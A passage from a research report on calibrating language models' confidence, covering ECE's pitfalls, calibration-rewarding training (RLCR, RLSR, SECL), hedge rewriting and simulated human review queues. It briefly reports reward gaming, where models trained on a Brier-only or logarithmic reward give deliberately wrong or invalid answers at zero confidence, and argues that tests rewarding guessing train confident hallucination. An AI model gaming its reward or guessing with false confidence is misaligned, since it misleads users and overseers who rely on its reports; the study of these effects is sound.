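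Zhang and colleagues had much less success with temperature scaling on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. With eight examples and a temperature fitted to each prompt, ECE fell from 0.123 to 0.080 on AG News but stayed at 0.210 on CB. They did better with scaling-binning, which fits a curve, sorts the results into ten equal-sized groups and gives every answer its group's average. This lowered ECE to 0.017 on AG News and 0.069 on CB, but only from 0.120 to 0.117 on RTE.

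One likely reason for the disagreement is that the models' errors differ in direction. Dhar and colleagues' models seem to have been mostly overconfident, which a single temperature can fix. If a model is overconfident in some ranges and underconfident in others, as the LLaMA results suggest, a temperature that helps some answers will harm others. Plotting a reliability diagram before choosing a correction is useful because the ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

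### What a single ECE figure hides

ECE depends on the choice of bins, and studies choose them differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers. Michael and colleagues use ten equally wide bins and an extra one for a stated confidence of exactly 100%. Dhar and colleagues use a smoothed version without bins.

ECE also depends on which probabilities are included. Kadavath and colleagues draw their calibration charts from the probabilities of all the options but calculate ECE from the chosen option only. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, and the chosen option is right 60% of the time while each of the others is right 13.3% of the time. The error is 0.10 for the chosen option and 0.033 for each of the others, so the average over all four is 0.05.

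A small test set inflates the measured ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model gave a confidence of 0.8 to all 86 LSAT questions, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.03 on average, and more if the answers were spread over several bins. Michael and colleagues report ECEs of 0.01 and 0.04 for two Gemini models on that set, and both are therefore hard to distinguish from zero.

Averaging over subjects can hide calibration errors, as with LLaMA-65B on MMLU. A test that combined LSAT and SAT questions could likewise hide overconfidence on one and underconfidence on the other.

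*Calibrate to Discriminate* (2024) mentions an alternative to ECE by Si and colleagues, the macro-average calibration error (MacroCE), which partly makes up for ECE's failure to measure ranking. MacroCE averages the distance between confidence and outcome separately for right and wrong answers, then takes the mean of the two averages. In the earlier example where all twenty answers had a confidence of 0.65, ECE was zero, but MacroCE would be 0.50, the mean of 0.35 for right answers and 0.65 for wrong ones.

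Abbasli and colleagues' results for uncorrected token probabilities on TriviaQA show that ECE can mislead someone choosing a model. Llama 3.1 8B was better calibrated than GPT-4 by ECE (0.046 versus 0.101), but its AUROC was 0.532, barely above chance, while GPT-4's was 0.789. A team that reviewed Llama's least confident answers would find hardly more errors than if it picked answers at random. The same number of reviews would catch a much larger share of GPT-4's errors.

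## Training experiments that aim at accurate confidence

Training can help a reviewer find more errors because it changes how the model produces its confidence, whereas a recalibration map that keeps answers in the same order can't. Researchers have lowered ECE by rewarding accurate confidence, by rewarding models for ranking right answers above wrong ones, and by making small updates while a model is in use. The rewards usually improved the ranking too, but the updates mostly made it worse. The recent experiments used open models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to leading commercial models.

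### What ordinary post-training does to confidence

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, satisfy human raters or solve problems, a stage called post-training. The best-known early evidence that post-training can harm calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023). They show that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions was close to its accuracy before post-training and clearly less so afterwards. Kadavath and colleagues saw a similar change in Anthropic's models after training on human preferences. Adjusting the temperature largely corrected the change, which suggests that the training had mostly distorted the scale of the probabilities.

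*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that post-training often makes models systematically overconfident. *CATTO* (Parikh, Sai and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on preferences weakens the link between a token's probability and whether the token is correct, and adds a term to the training objective to encourage accurate confidence.

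The picture is more mixed for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured stated confidence before and after training with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They trained on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two different paragraphs, or on mathematics problems:

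| Model and training task | Accuracy on that task | ECE on that task | ECE on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.45 → 0.49 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, HotpotQA | 16.4% → 61.7% | 0.79 → 0.38 | 0.48 → 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 61.1% → 62.7% | 0.34 → 0.36 | 0.28 → 0.29 |

ECE fell on the training task whenever accuracy rose a lot, but the models' confidence scores did not get better at separating right answers from wrong ones. After training on HotpotQA, nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B's confidence scores were between 0.9 and 1. If a model's confidence is always 100%, its ECE equals its error rate, and here the ECE was 0.37 with an accuracy of 63.0%. The AUROC was 0.50, which is no better than chance. On other tasks, accuracy barely changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

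Errors made with high confidence are hard to find by other means too. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines answers that a Mistral and a Qwen model gave with at least 0.95 confidence. Agreement between repeated answers was no better than chance at identifying the wrong ones (AUROC about 0.51), because the models kept repeating the same false answer. The best signal, taken from the model's final layer, reached an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.73. Withholding the least certain 20% of these answers raised accuracy among the rest by only 3.1 to 5.5 percentage points.

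### Why the reward matters

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because most tests reward guessing. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, any guess that has a chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. This is true even of a random guess at a birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

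A penalty for errors changes the best strategy. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, and for t = 0.95 it is 19. The costs used earlier in this report, 40 for an accepted error and 2 for a review, imply the same 19, because accepting a wrong answer wastes 38 and accepting a right one saves 2.

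Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt this kind of scoring, because a few extra tests for false statements would not outweigh the many that reward guessing. The same team repeats the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). The argument explains why a model trained to do well on tests that reward guessing would guess, but it doesn't measure how much of the overconfidence in today's models comes from grading rather than from other parts of training.

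A penalty with a fixed t also trains the model for only one cut-off. Damani and colleagues tried a similar reward, with 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile above a confidence of 0.5. They then told the trained model to answer everything and state its confidence. The AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.61, better than the 0.50 from ordinary training, but the ECE was still 0.31. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that the apparent advantage of training a model to abstain comes largely from better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain.

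To get accurate confidence over the whole scale, the reward has to depend on the stated number. Damani and colleagues start with 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one and subtract the Brier score of the stated confidence. If the model states a confidence of q and its chance of being right is p, then

average reward = p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]
= p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q = p, so the average reward is highest when the stated confidence is accurate. A model with a 60% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.36 if it states 0.6, 0.27 if it states 0.9, and 0.20 if it states 1. The p² term grows with p, so the model also gets a higher reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

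Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier part alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on only the Brier part, its ECE and accuracy both fell to zero.

Other scoring rules can create the same problem even when a right answer earns 1 point. The logarithmic score has no limit on its penalty for confident errors, and its formula implies that a deliberately wrong answer earns more on average than an honest one whose chance of being right is below about 65%. In a toy game where the model had to guess the next draw from five options, training with the logarithmic score led it to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. The model trained with the Brier score made valid guesses and was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, the model trained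 with the logarithmic score did not fall into this pattern and reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version.

### Training a model to state accurate confidence

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) made the first well-known attempt in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, using labels rather than rewards. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence, with its actual accuracy on each type of question as the target. If GPT-3 got 60% of one type right, the target for those questions was 60%. The resulting confidence was well calibrated, but they tested it only on mathematics.

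Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), needs only the right answers. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six other sets, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense:

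| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy on other tasks | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right/wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Right/wrong reward, with a second model to judge the answers | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

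RLCR improved both the average level of confidence and the ranking, but lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point. The ranking carried over to other tasks better than the level did. An ECE of 0.21 is still large, so a fixed review threshold could be badly wrong on a new task, though the scores would help to order a queue.

RLCR's gain on HotpotQA looks less impressive beside the answer-token probabilities that ordinary training with the right/wrong reward already provides. Those probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above RLCR's 0.69. Their ECE was 0.36, but a recalibration map could lower it without retraining. A team with a review budget and familiar questions would therefore gain nothing by using RLCR instead. On the other tasks, RLCR ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.60.

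Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave weaker results. RLCR matched the accuracy of ordinary training (72.7% compared with 72.9%) and lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, but its AUROC was 0.67, well below the 0.78 of a second model trained to judge the answers. Damani and colleagues raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78 by first showing the model 500 examples with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. But this version's accuracy on other tasks was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR, partly because the model often found the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. A warning against this in the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

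Two further tests by Damani and colleagues show that the reward improves calibration more than the extra reasoning does. When they asked the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE was still just 0.09. The analysis also lengthens the average reply from 113 tokens to 249.

In the second test, they took the ordinarily trained model and applied only the Brier reward to its analysis and confidence, but not to its answers. ECE fell to 0.08, but the AUROC was 0.53. The model had learned roughly how often it was right, but not which answers were wrong.

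The effect on ranking also varies with the model. For OLMo-2-7B, AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.51 with ordinary training and 0.58 with RLCR, and on other tasks it rose from 0.53 to 0.65. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 0.53 to 0.58 on HotpotQA and from 0.62 to 0.71 on other tasks. These gains are moderate, and similar training of Qwen3-8B by Wang, Luo and colleagues, described at the start of this report, brought none. Training therefore may not produce perfectly accurate confidence, even when that would earn the highest reward.

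### Rewarding the order of the answers

If people will use confidence only to decide which answers to accept, training can directly target how answers are ranked by confidence. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*. Their method, RLSR (reinforcement learning for selection reward), is designed to lower the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. They describe their work as the first to train language models for selective prediction, but SelectLLM, an earlier method described in *Calibrating LLMs for Selective Prediction*, also built selective prediction into fine-tuning.

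In AURC, a confident error counts for more than an unconfident one because it stays among the accepted answers at more levels of coverage. With N answers, the weight of the answer that ranks r-th from the bottom is

1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − r + 1)

RLSR weights each answer by its confidence rank, then gives a right answer its weight as a reward and a wrong answer the same amount as a penalty. For four answers, the weights from least to most confident are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08, so the most confident answer gains or loses 2.08. In training, the program ranks 1,536 responses at a time, 32 for each of 48 questions.

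This reward gives the model little reason to state an accurate percentage. If an answer has a chance p of being right, its average reward is (2p − 1) times its weight. Whenever p is above 0.5, the model does best by placing the answer as high as it can, whether p is 0.6 or 0.9. One would therefore expect a better ranking than from RLCR but worse calibration, and Luo and colleagues found that pattern with Qwen2.5-7B:

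| Training data | Tested on | AURC, RLCR | AURC, RLSR | ECE, RLCR | ECE, RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | Other tasks | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Mathematics | Other tasks | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.34 |

(The paper prints the 0.28 with a minus sign, which must be a misprint because ECE can't be negative.) AURC also falls when a model simply makes fewer errors, so a lower AURC doesn't necessarily mean that the ranking improved. But Luo and colleagues report that the methods had similar error rates when every question was answered, and that RLSR's error rate fell faster as coverage shrank. Among the most confident tenth of the HotpotQA answers, 66.0% were right with RLSR and 53.5% with RLCR.

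They also compared confidence on questions that all the methods got right or all got wrong, which removes differences in accuracy. RLSR's confidence averaged 0.89 when it was right and 0.52 when it was wrong, compared with 0.45 and 0.39 for RLCR and 1.00 and 0.98 for ordinary training. These figures somewhat exaggerate the difference in how well the methods rank right answers above wrong ones, because a gap between averages depends partly on how much of the scale a model uses.

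The RLCR model in this comparison may also have been weaker than the original. Its accuracy was nearly flat, at 53.5% in the most confident tenth of answers and 50.4% in the most confident half. Damani and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.69, and a confidence score that good should separate answers much better. The two teams averaged over different HotpotQA sets, but RLSR's advantage on this task still needs an independent test. The gap between the methods was much smaller on mathematics.

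Luo and colleagues then tested the models trained on HotpotQA on MedQA, which consists of questions from medical licensing exams, with a target of 75% accuracy among accepted answers. They chose each confidence threshold on 1,272 questions and applied it to 1,273 others. With ordinary training, no threshold reached the target, and temperature scaling could not change that because it kept the answers in the same order of confidence. RLCR accepted 1.4% of the test answers, of which 72.2% were right. RLSR accepted 3.0%, of which 78.9% were right.

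That is 13 right out of 18 answers for RLCR and 30 out of 38 for RLSR, so chance could easily explain the difference. With 8 errors in 38 answers, the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on RLSR's error rate is about 35%, well above the 25% allowed. Even if RLSR reliably met the target, doctors would still have to check 97% of the answers. The models got fewer than 60% of these questions right overall, which limits how much a better ranking can help.

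### Training while the model is in use

Rewarding right answers requires questions that a person or program can mark. SECL (self-calibrating language models), the method in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, uses no marked answers. It trains a model's stated confidence towards P(True), the score the model gives its own answer when checking it.

Models tend to say that any answer they are shown is true, so SECL compares the answer with alternatives:

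target = e^(P(answer)/τ) / [e^(P(answer)/τ) + Σ e^(P(alternative)/τ)]

where P is P(True) and τ is a temperature chosen for each model. With τ = 0.7, an answer with a P(True) of 0.90 and three alternatives with 0.85 each gets a target of only 0.26. If the stated confidence is far from the target, the program moves it a small step by adjusting a few added parameters. For example, if the model states 0.90 and the target is 0.30, a single step aims for 0.825. To save computation, the program trains on 50 questions in a row when it detects a new kind of question, then stops.

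The test was a stream of 2,000 questions from four benchmarks in turn. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point for every model. These are the results for the confidence scores:

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC of the P(True) target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.510 | 0.587 | 0.694 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.684 | 0.643 | 0.718 |
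| Gemma 2 2B | 0.256 | 0.056 | 0.558 | 0.548 | 0.650 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.251 | 0.110 | 0.600 | 0.521 | 0.675 |

ECE fell by more than half on all four models, but the ranking of answers got worse on three of them, and for Phi 3.5 Mini it ended close to chance. The P(True) target ranked answers better than the trained model in every case. A team that wants to find errors is therefore better off using the target directly, although it takes six model runs per question, while SECL takes 1.8 to 4.6.

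The formula also limits how high confidence can go. With τ = 0.7 and three alternatives, the highest possible target is 0.58, even if P(True) is 1 for the answer and 0 for the others. That can suit a model that is wrong about half the time, but with the earlier cost-based threshold of 0.95, nearly every answer would go to a person.

SECL's results depend on the order of the questions. With the four benchmarks in reverse order, ECE for Llama 3.1 8B fell only from 0.225 to 0.189. The results depend even more on the training target. When the researchers replaced P(True) with agreement among ten sampled answers, ECE for Llama 3.2 3B rose from 0.170 to 0.432, because the model learned the new target's overconfidence. For Qwen2.5-3B, the P(True) target was worse calibrated than stated confidence at every temperature they tried. The training needs no marked answers, but someone still has to mark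 some to check whether the target is well calibrated.

Continuous training can also make a review threshold unreliable. The bounds in the section on error rates assume that the confidence score stays the same after people have marked the held-out outputs. If SECL changes the score, the organisation has to freeze the model or test the threshold again.

### Rewriting the wording after generation

Researchers can also correct how confident an answer sounds without training the model that wrote it. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) do this for phrases such as "probably" and "I believe" in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*. Their program estimates confidence from the answer's wording, from token probabilities or from how well 20 sampled answers agree in meaning. It corrects the estimate with Platt scaling, fitted to marked answers, and looks up hedging phrases that convey about the same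 confidence. A language model then rewrites the answer with those phrases. For example, "The capital is Canberra" might become "The capital is probably Canberra."

Readers interpret such phrases differently, so the program represents each phrase by a range of perceived probabilities. It gets these ranges from three language models that stand in for human readers. Yeh and colleagues compared the models' judgements with human ones on an existing benchmark, but the main results use the models' judgements of how confident the text sounds.

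They tested the method on answers from five open models. With agreement between samples as the confidence signal, ECE of the perceived confidence fell by 50% on MMLU, 59% on the reading test SQuAD 2.0 and 45% on TruthfulQA. It fell by 30% to 62% when they fitted the correction on one of these sets and used it on another. These percentages don't show how much error remains, and even a halved ECE could be too high for a reader to rely on the confidence.

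The rewriting is not meant to change the answer's content, so it should not affect accuracy. Platt scaling normally keeps the order of the original signal, so any improvement in ranking must come from replacing the model's own choice of words with a better signal, such as agreement between samples. A program that sorts a review queue can use that signal as a number and skip the rewriting. The wording matters only when a person reading the answer must decide from the text whether to check it.

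## Simulated review queues

AUROC and the Brier score measure the quality of a confidence score only indirectly. A simulated review queue counts how many errors reviewers would find in a given number of reviews if they made no mistakes. Simulations show that a good ranking can greatly reduce the errors left in a system's output, but that a lower Brier score doesn't always lead to better review decisions. They also show that the best queue order depends on what reviewers can do about the errors they find.

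### How the simulation works

Researchers rank outputs with known answers by confidence, treat the lowest-ranked share as reviewed, and count the errors in the rest.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and the review budget is 20%. Reviewers who pick 200 outputs at random will find about 20 errors. Now suppose that a confidence ranking puts 60 of the errors among the 200 lowest scores:

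| Order of the queue | Errors found in 200 reviews | Errors left | Error rate among the 800 accepted | Accuracy of all 1,000 after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20 | 80 | 10% | 92% |
| By confidence | 60 | 40 | 5% | 96% |
| Perfect | 100 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

Compared with a random order, the ranking halves the number of errors left after review, and reviewers read about three outputs per error found instead of ten. Luck can't explain the difference, because reviewers using a random order would nearly always find between 12 and 28 errors. The score doesn't have to be especially good to achieve this. A score that only separated these 200 outputs from the other 800 would have an AUROC of about 0.72.

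*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines the wrong-answer exposure ratio as the share of wrong answers left unreviewed. It is 0.80 for the random order and 0.40 for the confidence ranking. The ratio can't reach zero when there are more errors than reviews. With 500 errors and 200 reviews, even a perfect ranking would leave 300 unreviewed, a ratio of 0.60.

Other simulations fix a threshold instead of a budget and count the errors among the outputs above it. The scale of the scores then matters as well as their order, so recalibration can change the result.

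### Questions, judgements and annotations

Some earlier work fixed a target accuracy and measured what share of questions a model could answer at that level. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained a question-answering model on one dataset and tested it on a mixture of that dataset and less familiar ones. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions. When its own probabilities determined which questions it answered, it could answer 48% of the mixture at 80% accuracy. A second model, trained to predict the first one's errors, raised this to 56%. For 1,000 questions, that would leave 440 for people instead of 520.

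In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025) apply the idea to language models that judge which of two chatbot answers is better. A cheap judge decides the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a stronger judge. They tested this on a subset of Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on such pairs. GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement with people on this subset. The chain of judges decided almost 80% of the cases and agreed with people on more than 80% of those. A person would need to review only the cases where every judge's confidence was too low.

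A fixed budget is closer to how a team checks a model's annotations, the labels it assigns to a large set of texts. Dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2025) study this in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection*. As Park and colleagues describe it, people check the least confident outputs within a budget, and success is measured by accuracy after checking. In the queue of 1,000, this is the 92% or 96% in the last column. This measure suits annotation well because whoever uses the labels cares about the quality of the whole set, not only the unchecked part.

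### Suppressing doubtful code revisions

When a language model revises code, it copies most of the text and changes a few places, so the average token probability can hide an uncertain edit. If 99 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.20, the average is 0.98, although the revision may well fail at that one token.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, compared such averages with scores based on the least certain tokens, the simplest being the lowest token probability. They tested 14 open models on fixing bugs, fixing security vulnerabilities and making changes requested in code-review comments. They then applied Platt scaling, using either one map per task or separate maps for clusters of similar revisions ("local" Platt scaling).

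With one map per task, the averages often failed completely. On the vulnerability task, with success defined as passing a security checker, Platt scaling gave every revision nearly the same corrected score for 11 of the 14 models. The remaining differences could still be used to rank revisions in a queue, but they were too small for a threshold to be useful.

In their simulation, Lin and colleagues suppressed every revision below a threshold and measured the share of correct revisions among the rest. If the scores are accurate, a threshold of 0.70 should leave revisions that are right at least 70% of the time. The table gives the highest thresholds for which this roughly held, using the best-performing model for each task:

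| Task and model | What counts as correct | Scores from all tokens | Scores from the least certain tokens, local Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs, CodeLlama-70B | Exact match with the human fix | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| | Closer to the human fix | 0.68 | 0.87–0.91 |
| Vulnerabilities, Llama 3.1 70B | Closer to the human fix | 0.36–0.37 | 0.54–0.65 |
| | Passes the security checker | 0.74 | 0.77–0.85 |
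| Review comments, CodeLlama-70B | Exact match with the human revision | 0.23–0.24 | 0.41–0.90 |
| | Closer to the human revision | 0.42 | 0.55–0.90 |

A developer who wanted 70% of the bug fixes on screen to match the human fix would see none with the older scores, because no revision scored above 0.44. With the newer scores, the developer would see some. A threshold of 0.90 is of little use, though, if only a handful of revisions reach it. The simulation measures how often the remaining revisions are right, so a team can't use it to estimate how many it would have to write or check by hand.

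The definition of "correct" also limits what a team can do with the results. If a revision counts as correct when it is closer to the human version, it may still contain a bug, so a developer has to finish it. Exact match is too strict, because it rejects good fixes that are written differently. For review comments, local Platt scaling also needed 20% to 40% of the new test data, or 180 to 360 marked revisions, to find good settings for the clusters.

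### Lower prediction error without better decisions

Dey and colleagues tested whether scores with a lower expected squared error, which they call prediction risk, lead to better decisions about review. They assigned a loss of 1 to each accepted error and a loss of c to each review, and assumed that reviewers are always right. The system accepts an answer if its score is at least 1 − c, following the rule described earlier.

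One of their tests used 598 mathematics problems, of which the open model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct got 73% right. The original score came from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. A "verifier" score was a version of P(True), from a second run of the same model. The researchers also recalibrated the original score by fitting an isotonic map to the verifier's Platt-scaled scores on other problems. These are the average losses per answer, with the share accepted in brackets:

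| Score | Brier score | Loss at c = 0.10 | Loss at c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.213 | 0.147 (58%) | 0.260 (98%) |
| Original, recalibrated | 0.197 | 0.104 (1%) | 0.245 (95%) |
| Verifier | 0.197 | 0.188 (89%) | 0.208 (90%) |
| Verifier, Platt scaling | 0.155 | 0.115 (55%) | 0.191 (85%) |
| None, review everything | – | 0.100 (0%) | 0.250 (0%) |

The recalibrated score and the unscaled verifier have almost the same Brier score, but the better choice for a team depends on the cost of a review. At a review cost of 0.10, the verifier's loss is nearly twice that of the recalibrated score, while at 0.25 it is clearly lower.

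The Platt-scaled verifier has by far the best Brier score and the lowest loss at a review penalty of 0.25. At a penalty of 0.10, however, it does worse than sending every answer to a person. Accepting answers then lowers the loss only if fewer than 10% of them are wrong, and the reported loss implies that about 13% were. Recalibrating the original score cut its loss from 0.147 to 0.104, but only because the system sent all but six of the 598 answers to review. The reported loss implies that three of those six were wrong.

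The Brier score can mislead here because it covers every possible review cost, while a team faces only one. For an answer with score s, the average loss over all values of c from 0 to 1 is

right answer: (1 − s)² / 2
wrong answer: 1/2 + s² / 2

Averaged over all answers, this is half the Brier score plus half the error rate. For a fixed set of answers, a lower Brier score therefore guarantees a lower loss averaged over all review costs, but the loss may not be lower at a particular cost.

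A tiny change in scores near the threshold can also greatly change how many answers are accepted. In another mathematics test, Dey and colleagues refitted the recalibration map on harder problems without using the marks for those problems. For the Qwen model, the expected squared error hardly changed, from 0.15117 to 0.15109. But the highest score fell from 0.900015 to 0.899516, just below the threshold of 0.90, so the share of answers accepted fell from 73% to zero. For the Llama model, the refitted map lowered the expected squared error from 0.238 to 0.232 and again sent every answer to review.

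The researchers then compared recalibration with choosing a new threshold for the original score in 24 cases, which combined two models, two sets of questions and six review costs. When both methods used all the marked answers, choosing a threshold directly gave a lower average loss in 23 cases. With a smaller set of marked answers, recalibration did better in 14 of the 24, and no difference was larger than 0.0007. The cases share data, so they are not independent tests. The original score had also already been recalibrated once, which left little to improve. Still, a team that needs only one threshold has no clear reason to recalibrate first.

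### Testing a new score before adopting it

A team with a new confidence score has to decide whether the improvement it sees is real. Dey and colleagues propose a test that works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it, for each marked question, by

1 − s × D / B

Here D is the new score's squared error minus the old one's, B is the largest possible size of D, and s is the fraction of the stake at risk. The stake grows when the new score does better. If the new score is no better, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so a team that adopts the score only at 20 limits its risk of a mistake to 5%. With s = 0.5 and a steady improvement of a tenth of B, each question multiplies the stake by 1.05, so it reaches 20 after 62 questions. The full test averages over five values of s and requires a larger stake when a team is choosing among several new scores.

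The researchers replayed this decision 47,400 times with stored answers, each time with a different selection of marked questions. The betting test adopted a score with a lower squared error on separate test questions in 43% of the replays. A more conventional test, which adds a margin of error based on the observed variance, did so in 15%. Neither adopted a score that did worse on the test questions. With 250 marked questions the rates were 67% and 17%, and with 500 they were 79% and 38%. The two sets of replays didn't draw on all the same data, so the extra marks may not explain the whole increase.

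These replays concern which score to use, not which outputs to review. Of the new scores adopted by betting, 99% were richer predictors used directly rather than recalibration maps. Because the test compares squared errors, a score that passes could still lead to worse decisions at a team's own threshold. The same bets would also work with the loss from review decisions in place of squared error, because they only require the difference in loss to be bounded.

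### Ranking by what a review would achieve

All the rankings so far put the answers most likely to be wrong first. Park and colleagues argue that this can waste reviews on errors that are hard to repair. They rank answers by

review value = r × c × h / q

where r is the estimated risk that the answer is wrong, c is how easily a reviewer could repair it, h is the impact of the error and q is the cost of the review. Suppose one answer has a 90% risk of overstating the scope of a finding, with c = 0.09 and h = 2. Another has a 50% risk of containing a wrong number that a reviewer could correct from a table, with c = 1 and h = 1. If both reviews cost 1, the review values are 0.16 and 0.50, so the wrong number comes first.

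When some reviews take longer than others, ranking by this formula doesn't always yield the most benefit in the time available. Suppose a reviewer has 10 minutes. One answer takes 6 minutes to review and has a benefit (r × c × h) of 7, and two others each take 5 minutes and have a benefit of 5. The first has the highest benefit per minute, but reviewing the other two yields a total benefit of 10 instead of 7. Park and colleagues avoid this problem in their main test by assuming that every review takes the same amount of time.

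They tested the ranking on 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. Half the answers were correct. The other half contained errors that the researchers had planted, such as a changed number or a reversed direction. They measured the share of wrong answers left unreviewed and, as a second measure, the share still wrong after repair. A wrong answer left the second count only if it was reviewed and a fixed rule classed it as repairable from the available evidence. These are the averages over 32 runs with a 20% budget:

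| Order of the queue | Wrong answers left unreviewed | Wrong answers left after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.800 | 0.911 |
| Self-confidence | 0.793 | 0.823 |
| Estimated risk only | 0.605 | 0.881 |
| Review value | 0.600 | 0.716 |
| Best possible | 0.600 | 0.600 |

The budget allowed 144 reviews, and there were 360 wrong answers, so every ranking had to leave at least 216 wrong answers (a fraction of 0.600) unreviewed. Both the risk ranking and the review-value ranking used almost all their reviews on wrong answers, but the risk ranking selected about 43 repairable errors, while the review-value ranking selected about 102.

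Ranking answers by the model's self-confidence found hardly more errors than a random order. This is a poor result for the kind of score most of this report covers, but the researchers made the wrong answers by altering correct ones, and a model's confidence might work better on its own mistakes.

The self-confidence result depends heavily on the second measure, which gives reviewers no credit for withholding a wrong answer they cannot correct. The self-confidence ranking reached only about 75 wrong answers, compared with 142 for the risk ranking, but it left fewer after repair because most of the 75 were repairable. If reviewers could withhold the answers they cannot correct, the risk ranking would leave 218 wrong answers in circulation and the self-confidence ranking 285. The review-value ranking would leave 216, almost the same as the risk ranking.

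### Easy repairs and serious errors

Park and colleagues set the values for ease of repair and impact by hand, one pair for each type of error. This table gives those values, with the results of the review-value ranking in one run:

| Type of error | Ease of repair (c) | Impact (h) | c × h | Share left unreviewed | Repairable by rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 60 of 60 |
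| Reversed direction | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 60 of 60 |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 32 of 60 |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0 of 120 |
| Distorted scope | 0.09 | 2 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0 of 60 |

Under the review-value ranking, reviewers would see nearly all the wrong numbers and none of the answers with a distorted scope. The formula includes impact, but ease of repair outweighed it. Weighted by impact, 0.668 of the total error remained unreviewed under the review-value ranking, compared with 0.549 under the risk ranking. A team most concerned about serious errors would therefore do better with the risk ranking here.

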